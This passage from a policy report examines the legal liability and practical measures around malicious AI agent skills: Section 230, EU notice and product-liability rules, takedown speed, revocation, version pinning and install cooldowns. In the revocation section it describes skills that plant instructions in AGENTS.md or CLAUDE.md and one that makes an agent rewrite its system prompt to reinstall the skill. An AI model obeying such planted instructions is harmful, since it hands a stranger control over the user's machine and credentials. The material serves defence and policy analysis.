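Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court decided that a service keeps this protection even after it receives notice of the material. The court feared that services would otherwise remove anything that drew a complaint. The protection doesn't cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims.

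The closest case to a malicious skill concerns Toast Plus, an app in Apple's App Store that allegedly posed as a cryptocurrency wallet. Hadona Diep said she downloaded the app in March 2021 and entered the private key to her coins, according to the Northern District of California's *Diep et al v. Apple, Inc* (2022). She and a second user, Ryumei Nagao, sued Apple. Diep claimed to have lost about $5,000 and Nagao about $500,000, according to *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog.

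In *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected seven of the ten claims, including negligence. Most of the seven blamed Apple for authorising the app, monitoring it badly or failing to remove it, and the court held that Section 230 protects those decisions. The court didn't consider whether anyone had warned Apple, because a warning wouldn't have changed the outcome.

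The other three claims relied on consumer protection law and concerned Apple's own statements, such as its description of the App Store as "a safe and trusted place". Section 230 doesn't cover what a company says itself, and the court added that Apple's terms of service can't excuse its false or misleading statements. The users won only a chance to rewrite their complaint, because the court saw good grounds for the lower court's view that it was too vague. The ruling isn't binding precedent.

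Skill marketplaces have a slightly perverse incentive to promise users little about security, because promises can expose them to lawsuits. SkillsMP told its users that it didn't scan for malware, so they could hardly claim that it had misled them. The TrojanPony skill was listed on skills.sh with passes from three security audits, which gives a victim a stronger basis for a claim, although a court might treat the passes as statements by the security firms and not by Vercel. An operator can still scan for malware without adding to this risk, as long as it doesn't advertise the results.

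The same immunity covers a decision to remove a skill, so an honest publisher would also struggle to sue over a mistaken removal. US operators therefore can't easily cite the law as a reason for hesitating to remove a reported skill.

### Rulings and bills that might narrow the immunity

The most relevant challenge comes from users who lost money on virtual slot machines in casino-style apps. They accused Apple, Google and Meta of distributing illegal gambling, processing the payments and taking a commission. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* reports that Judge Edward Davila let the suits proceed and authorised an immediate appeal. In July 2026 the privacy organisation EPIC urged the Ninth Circuit not to protect app stores that broker illegal transactions (*Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips*, 2026).

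A victory for the users would do little to help victims of a free skill. An earlier post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Section 230 Protect Apple's App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft*, suggests that even the Toast Plus victims could have used the casino argument only if Apple had handled money for the app. ClawHub and skills.sh don't charge for installs, so the argument would matter more if a marketplace began selling skills.

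*Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, may be more useful to victims. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect them. A victim could make the same argument about the trending list on skills.sh, which promoted the malicious skills that Zenity Labs found. However, sorting a list by installs involves less choice by the platform than building a personal feed, and other courts have read the statute differently.

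On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta had appealed too early after a lower court refused to dismiss claims about social media addiction. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the court did not decide whether Meta was immune, although the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit rejects Meta, TikTok bid for immediate appeal of Section 230* (2026) describes the ruling as a denial of immunity. A company that loses a Section 230 argument must now normally wait until the end of the case to appeal, which makes lawsuits more expensive for operators. The casino appeal was an exception because the judge had authorised it.

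Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, object that the statute's main benefit was to end bad lawsuits as early as possible. Deeplinks' *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that the ruling affects small services as well as Meta, which can afford to defend itself. A volunteer-run marketplace with no income could close over a lawsuit it would eventually have won.

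Two proposals in Congress are aimed at companies that build AI, so they would be most relevant to an agent maker that also runs a marketplace. A Senate draft of September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled by the end of September.

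### The European notice procedure

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects a hosting service from liability for its users' files as long as the service doesn't know they are illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to keep that protection, but the law doesn't specify a number of hours.

Every hosting service must give people an easy way to submit a notice of illegal material electronically. It must ask for the exact location of the material, an explanation of why it is illegal, the reporter's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The law treats a notice as giving the operator knowledge of the illegal material if a diligent operator could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice that shows the line of code sending a user's passwords to a stranger should be enough. The money-radar skill, which steered users to products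 that earned its publisher a commission, is a harder case because an operator might need a lawyer to decide whether it broke consumer law.

The operator must confirm that it has received the notice and report its decision without undue delay. These duties would have helped OpenSourceMalware, which wrote to OpenClaw's team several times in early 2026 before getting an answer.

Operators have no general duty to search for illegal material, and they don't lose their protection merely by searching voluntarily. But a search can give an operator knowledge of a specific malicious skill, which it must then act on. A marketplace that never scans avoids this risk. The thousands of skills that ClawHub's system rated suspicious probably don't count as known malware, since most such alerts are wrong, but an operator with cautious legal advice might still prefer not to have such a list.

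The act also has trusted reporters, which it calls trusted flaggers. A national regulator gives this status to organisations that are expert, accurate and independent of the platforms, and platforms must handle their notices first. Individuals can't get the status, so Kamil Mańkowski, the volunteer whose reports help PyPI quarantine malware, wouldn't qualify on his own. Unlike PyPI's scheme, the act doesn't provide for automatic quarantine when a trusted flagger reports something.

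Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are exempt from the trusted-flagger rules, the internal appeals system and the duty to publish response times. They must still accept notices and act on them. The exemption is sensible for small teams, but it means official reports won't include how quickly small marketplaces respond.

Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission directly supervises the largest platforms, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. In September 2025 it sent Apple and Google a request for information about how they dealt with fake financial apps, which was not a finding that either company had broken the law. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025,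 concerned transparency. A separate inquiry into how X handled illegal content was still open when the paper was written.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A correction published on 7 May 2026 applies the directive to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the old wording, "after 9 December". EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* lists 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the rules into national law.

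The directive compensates only some kinds of damage, and doesn't cover most of the harm that malicious skills are known to have done in 2026. It covers damage including injury and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for work, such as family photos wiped by a skill. It doesn't cover the copying of passwords, which destroys no data, or the loss of a programmer's source code, which is professional data. It may not cover stolen cryptocurrency either, since the thief takes it without damaging it.

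A marketplace is liable as a platform only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, was the supplier. The victim must also have asked it to identify a responsible company in the EU or the marketplace's own supplier, and it must have failed to do so within a month. A free skill from an anonymous GitHub account may not involve a trader. Where the rule does apply, it gives operators an incentive to keep records on their publishers but none to remove listings quickly.

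An agent maker with its own directory could be more exposed to liability. A manufacturer is also liable for a defective component that it authorises someone else to connect to its product. If an agent installs skills from its maker's directory, a victim could argue that the maker authorised them. The maker couldn't avoid liability through its terms of service or by pointing out that a criminal had contributed to the damage. No court has tested this argument, and the limits on recoverable damage would still rule out claims for most password thefts.

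The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect most volunteers, but it may not protect a company that gives skills away to attract customers, because the directive can treat a free product as commercial.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are using, must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. As adopted, the Act applies these reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027.

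These duties matter mainly for companies that make agents, since attackers won't report their own skills. Severe incidents include those that could let malicious code run on users' systems, so a wave of malicious skills in an agent maker's own marketplace might qualify. However, the 24-hour limit applies to the report, so a company could meet it while leaving the skills up.

Open-source projects have much lighter duties. The act doesn't cover non-commercial software, and hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a supplier. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have some duties but can't be fined. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the skill format, might be one of these foundations, but its duties would cover the software it supports, not listings on other people's marketplaces.

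### A commercial index and a volunteer-run host

Suppose a company with several hundred employees runs an index like skills.sh, while a few unpaid volunteers run a small marketplace that stores its own files. Both receive the same notice about a password stealer.

| Rule | Commercial index | Volunteer-run host |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Protects it if it leaves the listing up | The same |
| US copyright notices | Must remove the link to keep its protection | Must remove the files to keep its protection |
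| Digital Services Act, notices | Apply if the index counts as a hosting service | Apply unless the service is too uncommercial to be covered |
| Digital Services Act, trusted flaggers | Apply if it counts as an online platform | Exempt because it is small |
| Product Liability Directive | Unlikely to apply to free skills | Very unlikely to apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to software the company supplies itself | Mostly outside |

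It is unclear whether the skills.sh index counts as a hosting service under European law, which defines one as a service that stores information at the request of the person who provides it. Vercel adds a skill to the index after somebody installs it, so the publisher may never have asked for a listing. In the European Union, such questions are settled case by case, according to what the service technically does. If a regulator decided that the index isn't a host, the notice procedure wouldn't apply to it. GitHub, which stores the files, clearly is a host, so the reporter could still send a binding notice to GitHub.

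The volunteers store files, but the act covers only services "normally provided for remuneration". Advertising income can count as remuneration even if users pay nothing. A marketplace with no income might be outside the act, in which case neither notice would create a duty under it.

US copyright law is much clearer. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 explicitly covers links as well as stored files, so the index and the host both have a good reason to act on a valid notice. If an attacker copies a skill, its owner could therefore have more legal power over the copy than a person whose passwords the copy steals. However, many skills have open-source licences that allow copying, and an attacker who follows the licence does not infringe copyright.

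### Hoax copyright notices

Copyright law gives the clearest evidence that liability after notice makes operators remove things quickly, but it also shows that they may do so without checking the complaint. In 2004 the researchers Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859 and long out of copyright, with a British and an American internet provider. They then complained in the name of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British provider took the text down almost immediately. The American provider asked for the details that US law requires, including a statement under penalty of perjury, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint.

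The same year, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom repeated the test with ten Dutch providers, using an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli. Seven removed it, some within hours. With such a small sample, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, but even 35% would be bad for a text that stated its date.

The providers could have rejected these complaints after a minute's reading, but they had little reason to read them. Suppose an operator receives 100 notices, of which 80 are correct. Checking a notice costs $50, and removing a legitimate add-on costs the operator $5 in complaints. Checking all 100 costs $5,000, while removing everything unread costs 20 × $5 = $100. Raising the damages for ignoring a correct notice wouldn't change the choice, because both policies avoid those damages. The operator will check only if each mistaken removal costs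 it more than $250.

The perjury statement made false notices riskier to send. The Digital Services Act requires only a statement of good faith, although larger platforms must also suspend people who often send baseless notices. The safety of fast removal also depends on the quality of the notices. PyPI's early quarantines were almost never mistaken, so acting first and checking later was quite safe there. A law that required the same speed for anonymous complaints would cause many more mistakes.

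### What deadlines have achieved

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the Digital Services Act largely replaced in 2024, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. Tonneau and colleagues measured removals on Twitter while the law was in force. They had people label a sample of 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022, and checked five months later which were still online. About 20% of the hateful tweets were gone. The share was no higher for German tweets than for tweets in languages not covered by a comparable law.

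This is discouraging, but it doesn't directly test the deadline. The law applied only to reported posts, and the researchers couldn't see which tweets had been reported. They also used Twitter's definition of hate speech instead of German criminal law, and measured whether tweets disappeared, not how quickly. Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz found in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022) that posts about refugees became less hateful after the law. The law may therefore have had an effect that comparing removal rates wouldn't show.

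The penalties may have been too weak to change removal times. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that Twitter could have prevented 80% of users' engagement with German hate speech for about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million. A company that compared only these costs would save money by paying for moderation only if it expected more than about a 40% chance of the maximum fine each year. Facebook was fined €2 million and Telegram about €5.1 million, but for reasons other than slow removal. Facebook had underreported complaints, and Telegram lacked a reporting channel and a legal representative.

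Platforms responded quickly to complaints under the German law and a similar Austrian one. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, cite company reports from 2022 in which platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours of a notice. The law doesn't fully explain this speed. Under a voluntary EU code, the share of hate speech notices that platforms assessed within 24 hours had already risen from 40% in late 2016 to 82% by early 2018, when the German deadlines had only just taken full effect. The threat of legislation probably encouraged that improvement, but its effect can't be separated from that of the code.

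A deadline that starts with a notice also doesn't shorten the time before the notice, which is most of the time that illegal content stays up. Truong and colleagues estimated from 2024 records that illegal posts stayed up for an average of about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 286 on YouTube, even though most platforms reported a median response of less than 24 hours after a notice. If Facebook's typical response takes a day, an instant response would shorten a 31-day exposure by about 3%. Their simulation of how posts spread suggests that cutting the total time online to a day would reduce the number of people who see illegal content by about 60%, which a deadline for answering notices could not achieve.

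A 24-hour deadline wouldn't have changed anything in the 2026 Zenity campaign, because Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of a notice that came three weeks late. In the omnicogg case, also from 2026, it could have led to removal more than six weeks earlier, but only if JFrog had sent ClawHub a notice. PyPI would have missed the deadline for about 160 of its 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Fining its volunteers for those would be unfair, since they handled the rest within 24 hours.

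Deadlines can also conflict with free speech. France's constitutional court struck down a 24-hour removal rule in 2020, partly because platforms would have had to decide whether content was legal before a court could. Malware raises less of a concern because removing code that steals passwords doesn't suppress an opinion, and an operator can quarantine the code while someone reviews it.

### Before and after the Digital Services Act

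Platforms must send the European Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database, which opened on 25 September 2023. In one comparison, moderation appears much faster for content posted after that date. *Automated Transparency* (2024) reports that the average time from posting to moderation was 457.9 days for content posted before the database opened and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards.

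Most of this gap could come from right truncation, which also makes recent malware look short-lived. Posts made before the launch could have been up for years before a platform acted on them, while posts made after it had not existed long enough to show long delays. A fair comparison would follow posts from before and after the launch for the same length of time.

The records have problems. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that X reported acting on every item on the day the user posted it, which is hard to believe for a large platform. Pinterest reported taking more than 30 days in 71% of cases. Truong and colleagues left X out of their study because its data looked suspicious.

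Apple's median response time to EU notices didn't improve between two successive reports, though hardly any of those notices can have concerned malware. So there is no good evidence yet that the act has sped up the removal of malicious software. Moore and Clayton found that phishing sites disappeared within hours even though no law prescribed a notice, which suggests that fast removal doesn't require legal duties when somebody presses hard enough for it.

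### When liability makes operators careful

Economists have mostly studied the effects of platform liability with models instead of removal data. In *Holding Platforms Liable* (2021), Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier consider a platform that connects users with safe and harmful firms. If victims can sue a harmful firm and collect damages, the platform doesn't need to be liable, because the firm's own liability deters it from joining. If the firm can't pay, making the platform liable gives the platform a reason to find and remove harmful firms, or to charge fees high enough to deter them.

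Publishers of malicious skills are an extreme case of a firm that can't pay damages, because victims rarely know who the publishers are. In the earlier model of an operator's effort, liability makes the operator bear more of the harm, so it chooses a shorter delay. Charging publishers would be difficult on a free marketplace, but a refundable deposit might similarly deter attackers who open accounts in bulk.

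Hua and Spier also find that the best level of platform liability may be less than the full harm. Users who know that a platform is risky use it less, so the platform already loses business by admitting harmful firms. Adding full liability could make it exclude too many firms. This argument for lower liability is weaker for skills, because many victims never discover that a skill caused their losses and so have no reason to leave the platform.

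*The Economics of Platform Liability* (Yassine Lefouili and Leonardo Madio, 2022) discusses how liability may lead a platform to remove lawful material to be safe, or to pass its costs on to users. Fixed legal costs also weigh more heavily on small platforms. A marketplace that earns nothing can't recover even a modest expected loss, so its volunteers may reasonably close it even if it is very useful. Its users might then install skills directly from GitHub, where nobody would check them.

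*Platform Liability and Innovation* (2021), by Doh-Shin Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, examines platforms that sell products infringing on other people's inventions. Removing imitations protects innovators from competition, which encourages them to innovate. But if buyers leave because there is less choice, innovators lose customers and may end up worse off. Users won't leave because a platform removes a skill that steals passwords, but a nervous operator might also remove harmless unofficial tools, and honest publishers would lose the users who left as a result.

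The case for liability is strongest when a commercial operator ignores a detailed notice about a malicious skill. The attacker is out of reach, the user can't see the danger, and the operator can stop new installs in seconds at almost no cost. Under Section 230, the operator can leave the skill up for months and owe the victims nothing. That immunity does not appear to benefit free speech or innovation.

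Defenders of immunity can reply that such operators are rare. Nearly every documented notice about a malicious skill led to removal within days or weeks, so liability might speed up removal only slightly while exposing every marketplace to hoaxes and lawsuits. It could also discourage scanning and honest safety information. This reply is persuasive for notices from well-known security firms, which account for most of the documented cases, but much weaker for reports from ordinary users, because nobody has measured how operators treat them.

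A narrow rule could meet most of these objections. It would require commercial operators to quarantine an add-on soon after receiving a notice that identifies the harmful code. It would also protect them from claims over a short, mistaken quarantine. Volunteers could have the same protection without being penalized for acting too late. The rule would not prevent harm in the weeks before anyone sends a notice.

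## Protecting users when removal comes late

Delisting an add-on stops new installs from one marketplace. Other servers may still have copies, and an agent with a malicious skill installed will follow its instructions until somebody disables the skill or deletes its files. Before anyone has found the malware, users can protect themselves by pinning add-ons to specific versions or refusing very new ones.

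### Go modules that outlived their repositories

The best measurement of copies surviving a takedown comes from Go, a programming language whose packages, called modules, are mostly hosted on GitHub. Go's tools normally fetch modules through a proxy that Google runs. The proxy keeps a copy of each version it has served so that programmers can rebuild old software from identical code. If GitHub deletes a module's repository, the proxy may still have the copy.

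Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, studied a 2025 campaign that copied legitimate modules to new accounts and added code that downloads and runs malware when a program imports the module. They found 2,113 malicious GitHub repositories by hand, partly by following the fake accounts that had starred them. They also narrowed 12.3 million entries in the proxy's public index to 60,232 modules that shared a name with another owner's module, then scanned the code. The scan found 2,289 malicious versions, only 390 of which matched a repository they had found by hand.

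Their smaller test covers those 390. By June, 74 of the repositories had disappeared from GitHub, but in July the proxy still served all 74 modules. Even allowing for chance, the proxy probably still serves more than 95% of modules like these.

The larger test covers all 2,289 versions. The repositories behind 1,586 of them were gone by August. The proxy had served at least 1,577 of those 1,586 versions (99.4%) in July. The download tool had fetched the other nine from GitHub, which it tried only when the proxy failed.

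The paper's abstract says the modules in the 99.4% "remained retrievable", which is too strong. The downloads came a month before the check on GitHub, so some repositories may still have been up when the proxy served their modules. At least 1,577 malicious versions had reached the proxy and had lost their repositories by August, but only the 74 show that copies survived a takedown.

Neither test measures how many victims there were, and some of these modules may have had none. It was also still possible to act on the proxy's copies. GitHub removed 684 repositories and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions, but only after Bae and Yagemann reported their findings to both organisations.

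### Mirrors and copied skills

Package registries have a similar problem with mirrors, which are copies of a registry that universities and companies run to give their users faster downloads. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports more than 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors in the first half of 2024. The mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 781 of them and Tencent's had 168. PyPI had not formally notified the mirrors of its removals.

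Some mirrors keep packages after the registry deletes them. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that Bandersnatch, a common mirroring program, may copy new packages without copying deletions. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) relied on such copies, searching 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for malware that the registries had already deleted.

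Nobody has published a comparable count for skills. After Vercel and GitHub removed the fake Paperclip and Browser Use skills in August 2026, Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might remain in other repositories, on aggregator sites and on users' machines. Li and colleagues state that copies did remain. They add that the attacker had put the same installation file in seven locations, so removing one left the others reachable. According to Zenity Labs, however, the seven locations were folders in a single repository, and deleting that repository would have removed them all. The TrojanPony campaign is better evidence of replication, because AIR counted 413 forks of its malicious skills after the original account was gone.

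### How revocation works elsewhere

Revocation needs a connection between the operator and the software on the user's machine. The operator adds the malicious add-on to a blocklist. The user's software downloads the list, checks it against the installed add-ons, and disables or deletes any match.

Chrome automatically disables extensions that Google has marked as malware. If an extension leaves the store for another reason, such as a policy violation, Chrome's safety check flags it and lets the user decide whether to remove it. In the group of nearly identical wallpaper extensions that Moreno and colleagues studied, Google labelled only about a third as malware, so users of the others might have kept running the same code.

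Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious. Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on most Android phones, can warn the user about a harmful app, disable it or remove it. It also checks apps from outside Google Play, so it can catch a copy from another store.

There is little public evidence of how quickly these systems reach users, or how many they miss. One example is DroidDream, malware in Google's Android store that Google learned about on 1 March 2011. Google said it removed the apps from the store within minutes, but it didn't announce their remote removal from phones until 5 March. DroidDream had used flaws in Android to gain deeper control of the phones, so Google also had to send a separate update to undo that. Phones that are switched off or offline can't receive the removal command or the update.

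### Why skills have no such path by default

Once a skill's folder is on the user's machine, the agent reads it without checking whether the marketplace still lists the skill. Li and colleagues point out that the skills standard defines no way to revoke installed copies. The Next Web reports that anyone who had installed one of the fake skills had to remove it by hand.

Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not be enough. Li and colleagues describe how a skill can write instructions into files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent can't tell these instructions from the user's own. According to The Next Web, Zenity found one skill that told the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill after deletion. Removing the skill also can't recover stolen passwords. Zenity Labs advises users to treat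 the whole machine as compromised if the malware ran, and to replace any passwords and keys the malware could have read.

Claude Code appears to have a partial revocation system for plugins, which can contain skills. An unofficial copy of its code, *source dump of claude code*, includes a routine that compares installed plugins with each marketplace's current list and uninstalls any that are no longer listed. The routine runs only for marketplaces that have turned on a setting called forceRemoveDeletedPlugins, and it skips plugins that only a company's administrator has installed.

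Anthropic's *discover plugins*, the official guide to installing plugins, doesn't mention this setting, so users can't easily tell which marketplaces use it. According to the guide, though, plugins that a user or organisation turns on through a claude.ai account are copied to the user's machine when Claude Code starts, and turning one off there removes it in the same way. A session that is already open keeps the old plugin until the user reloads it. An administrator who learns of a malicious plugin could use this to remove it from a whole company.

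Neither route covers a skill that someone copied from GitHub by hand. To cover those skills too, the agent could check a fingerprint of each skill's files against a public list of known malware every time it starts. This would also catch exact copies from other marketplaces, but an attacker could evade the check by changing one word, which would change the fingerprint.

### Who should control revocation

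The main objection to remote revocation is that it gives a company power over files on other people's computers. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles after learning that the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon apologised and, to settle a lawsuit, agreed not to delete books remotely except in a few situations, such as a court order or harmful code in the file.

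Operators can also mistake harmless add-ons for malware. In February 2025 Microsoft suspected that two colour-theme extensions with about nine million installs were malicious. It removed them from the VS Code marketplace, and VS Code disabled users' copies. Microsoft later concluded that the extensions were harmless, apologised and restored them. If it had only delisted them, existing users would hardly have noticed the mistake.

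Automatically removing installed copies when a publisher is banned could make the damage worse. *skills registry threat models* (2026) warns that several skill marketplaces don't separate blocking a version, removing a skill and banning its publisher, so one false alarm can hide everything a publisher has made. With automatic removal, a thief who uploaded one malicious skill from a stolen account could also cause thousands of people to lose tools they rely on.

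These are good reasons to limit revocation, but not to abandon it. An operator could restrict it to confirmed malware and to the exact files involved. The agent could disable a skill instead of deleting it, explain why, and let the user turn it back on. Mistakes would then be easy to reverse, as they are with quarantine on PyPI. Bae and Yagemann propose a public record of each blocked module version and when the block began, mainly to help investigators trace attacks. A similar record for skills would also let outsiders check whether an operator was abusing its power.

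With those limits, the case for revocation is strong. A user who has installed a password stealer has already given a stranger control of the machine, and letting the marketplace switch off that one skill is a much smaller risk.

### Pinning a version

Pinning means installing one exact version of a skill and keeping it until the user chooses another. This protects people who have a harmless version from later malicious updates. It does not help someone whose pinned version is already malicious, and that person may keep using it long after the marketplace has removed it.

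Pinning a package to a version number isn't enough for security, because the files behind that number can change. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a hash of each package. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so the installer can refuse a file whose hash doesn't match. The Python command "pip freeze" lists only names and versions, so its output doesn't count as a lock file.

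Skills mostly lack this protection. According to *skills registry threat models*, a skill's version is usually whatever the publisher's GitHub branch contains at installation. Lock files, where they exist, typically record the name and version but not a hash, even though many marketplaces already calculate one for each file.

Missing hashes are especially risky when a marketplace lets someone else reuse a deleted skill's name. The same post describes a 90-day wait before the name becomes available again. Suppose a publisher deletes a popular skill on 1 January. An attacker could take the name in April and upload a malicious skill with the same version number, and it would still match a lock file without hashes.

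Li and colleagues suggest tying the user's approval to a hash of the skill's contents, so that any change would require a new approval. Users might tire of this when a skill changes often and start approving updates without reading them. Li and colleagues also consider asking only after large changes, but one added line is enough to download a password stealer. Neither method would detect a change to a web page that the skill tells the agent to read, which is how AIR altered its test skill.

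### Waiting before installing

A waiting period, which developers call a cooldown, blocks new versions until they have been public for a set time. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) describes how five JavaScript package managers added one within six months, starting in September 2025. Cooldown lengths vary widely. VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, while Snyk waits 21 days before proposing a routine package upgrade.

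Delaying updates is still uncommon unless a tool does it by default. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. In the ten months after GitHub introduced the option to delay updates, 135 projects (9%) adopted it. Of the configurations that set a general delay, 64% used seven days. GitHub made a three-day delay the default in July 2026 (Willison, 2026).

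The survival curve $S(t)$ from the start of the report can show how much a wait helps. Waiting $w$ days avoids a share of malicious add-ons equal to

$$1 - S(w).$$

In the example with ten hypothetical skills, $S$ fell to 0.6 on day 1 and to 0.3 on day 5. A one-day wait would therefore avoid 40% of the attacks, and a seven-day wait would avoid 70%. The skills were available for an average of 4.9 of their first ten days. A user could still have installed them during an average of 3.9 of those days after waiting one day, or 0.9 after waiting a week.

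Real attacks vary much more than this. The table applies the same two waits to cases from earlier sections.

| Attack | Exposure time | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, hijacked package | 2.5 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| axios, hijacked package | About 3 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| telnyx, hijacked package | 3.7 hours | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| ClawHavoc, main wave | At most 4 days | Probably doesn't | Avoids most of it |
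| postmark-mcp, MCP server | About 8 days | Doesn't | Leaves about 1 day of exposure |
| Fake Paperclip skills | 22 days | Doesn't | Leaves 15 days |
| omnicogg, skill | More than 6 weeks | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| Credential stealer on PyPI | 3 years and 8 months | Doesn't | Doesn't |

A one-day wait would avoid all three package hijackings but probably none of the four attacks through agent add-ons. Even a one-week wait would avoid only one of those four. VS Code's two-hour delay would be too short to avoid any attack in the table.

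These cases aren't a representative sample. William Woodruff, a security engineer who promoted waiting periods in 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks on software packages he examined had lasted less than a week. In the larger npm census by Santos-Grueiro, 76% of malicious versions had a public advisory within a day and 83% within a week, so most of the benefit of waiting came from the first day. Skills probably need longer waits than packages, at least until marketplaces find malicious ones faster.

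A waiting period for skills also needs a reliable start date. *package managers need to cool down* points out that Dependabot dates add-ons for GitHub's automation service by when the programmer saved the code, which can be months before its release. Git, the system that records these dates, lets programmers set them to any value. An attacker could make a new skill look a year old, so the marketplace should start the waiting period when it first detects the changed files.

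### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait before installing a new release depend on others to install the malware first and get hacked. By this argument, if everyone waited a week, nobody would discover the attack in that time, and everyone would install the malware on the eighth day.

The usual reply is that scanners and researchers find most malware, and they don't need to wait before examining new releases. The cases in this report largely support that. Two trusted reporters caught the telnyx attack, researchers found the fake Paperclip skills while testing a large batch, and security companies exposed most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. But PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and that attack might have taken longer to discover if all of them had been waiting to install new releases.

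Waiting can fail even when everyone else is vigilant. Vishal Agarwal told ReversingLabs that a 12-hour wait would have prevented most of the damage from the axios attack, but that patient attackers will delay the malicious behaviour until the wait is over. Scanners would then observe no suspicious behaviour during the wait, although they might still find the hidden code.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* recommends an upload queue instead of cooldowns. The registry would hold each new version for a few days before anyone could install it, while scanners examined the files and the registry notified the project's maintainers. A maintainer whose password had been stolen could then stop the attacker's release before it reached anyone. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds most new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

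A queue would suit skill marketplaces well. It would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, and it would work even if the agent chooses and installs the skill itself. But the registry has to run the queue, whereas users can already set their own waiting periods. A queue on skills.sh also wouldn't stop anyone from installing skills directly from GitHub.

### Security fixes that can't wait

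The blogger insanitybit (2025) objects in *on dependency cooldowns* that waiting, even when it works, delays bug fixes and security patches that users often need sooner. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a seven-day wait gives them another week to do so.

Most update tools make exceptions to their waiting periods. Dependabot and Renovate, for example, skip the wait for known security fixes. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a published security warning. PyPI recommends that programmers who use waiting periods also scan for known flaws, so that they notice when they need an urgent update.

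These exceptions depend on somebody identifying the fix as urgent, so a fix without a public warning still has to wait. A skill marketplace shouldn't let publishers mark their own updates as urgent, because an attacker with a stolen account would label the malicious version a security fix. Exempting trusted publishers is risky for the same reason. VS Code skips its two-hour delay for extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI, so a hijacked extension from one of them would reach users immediately.
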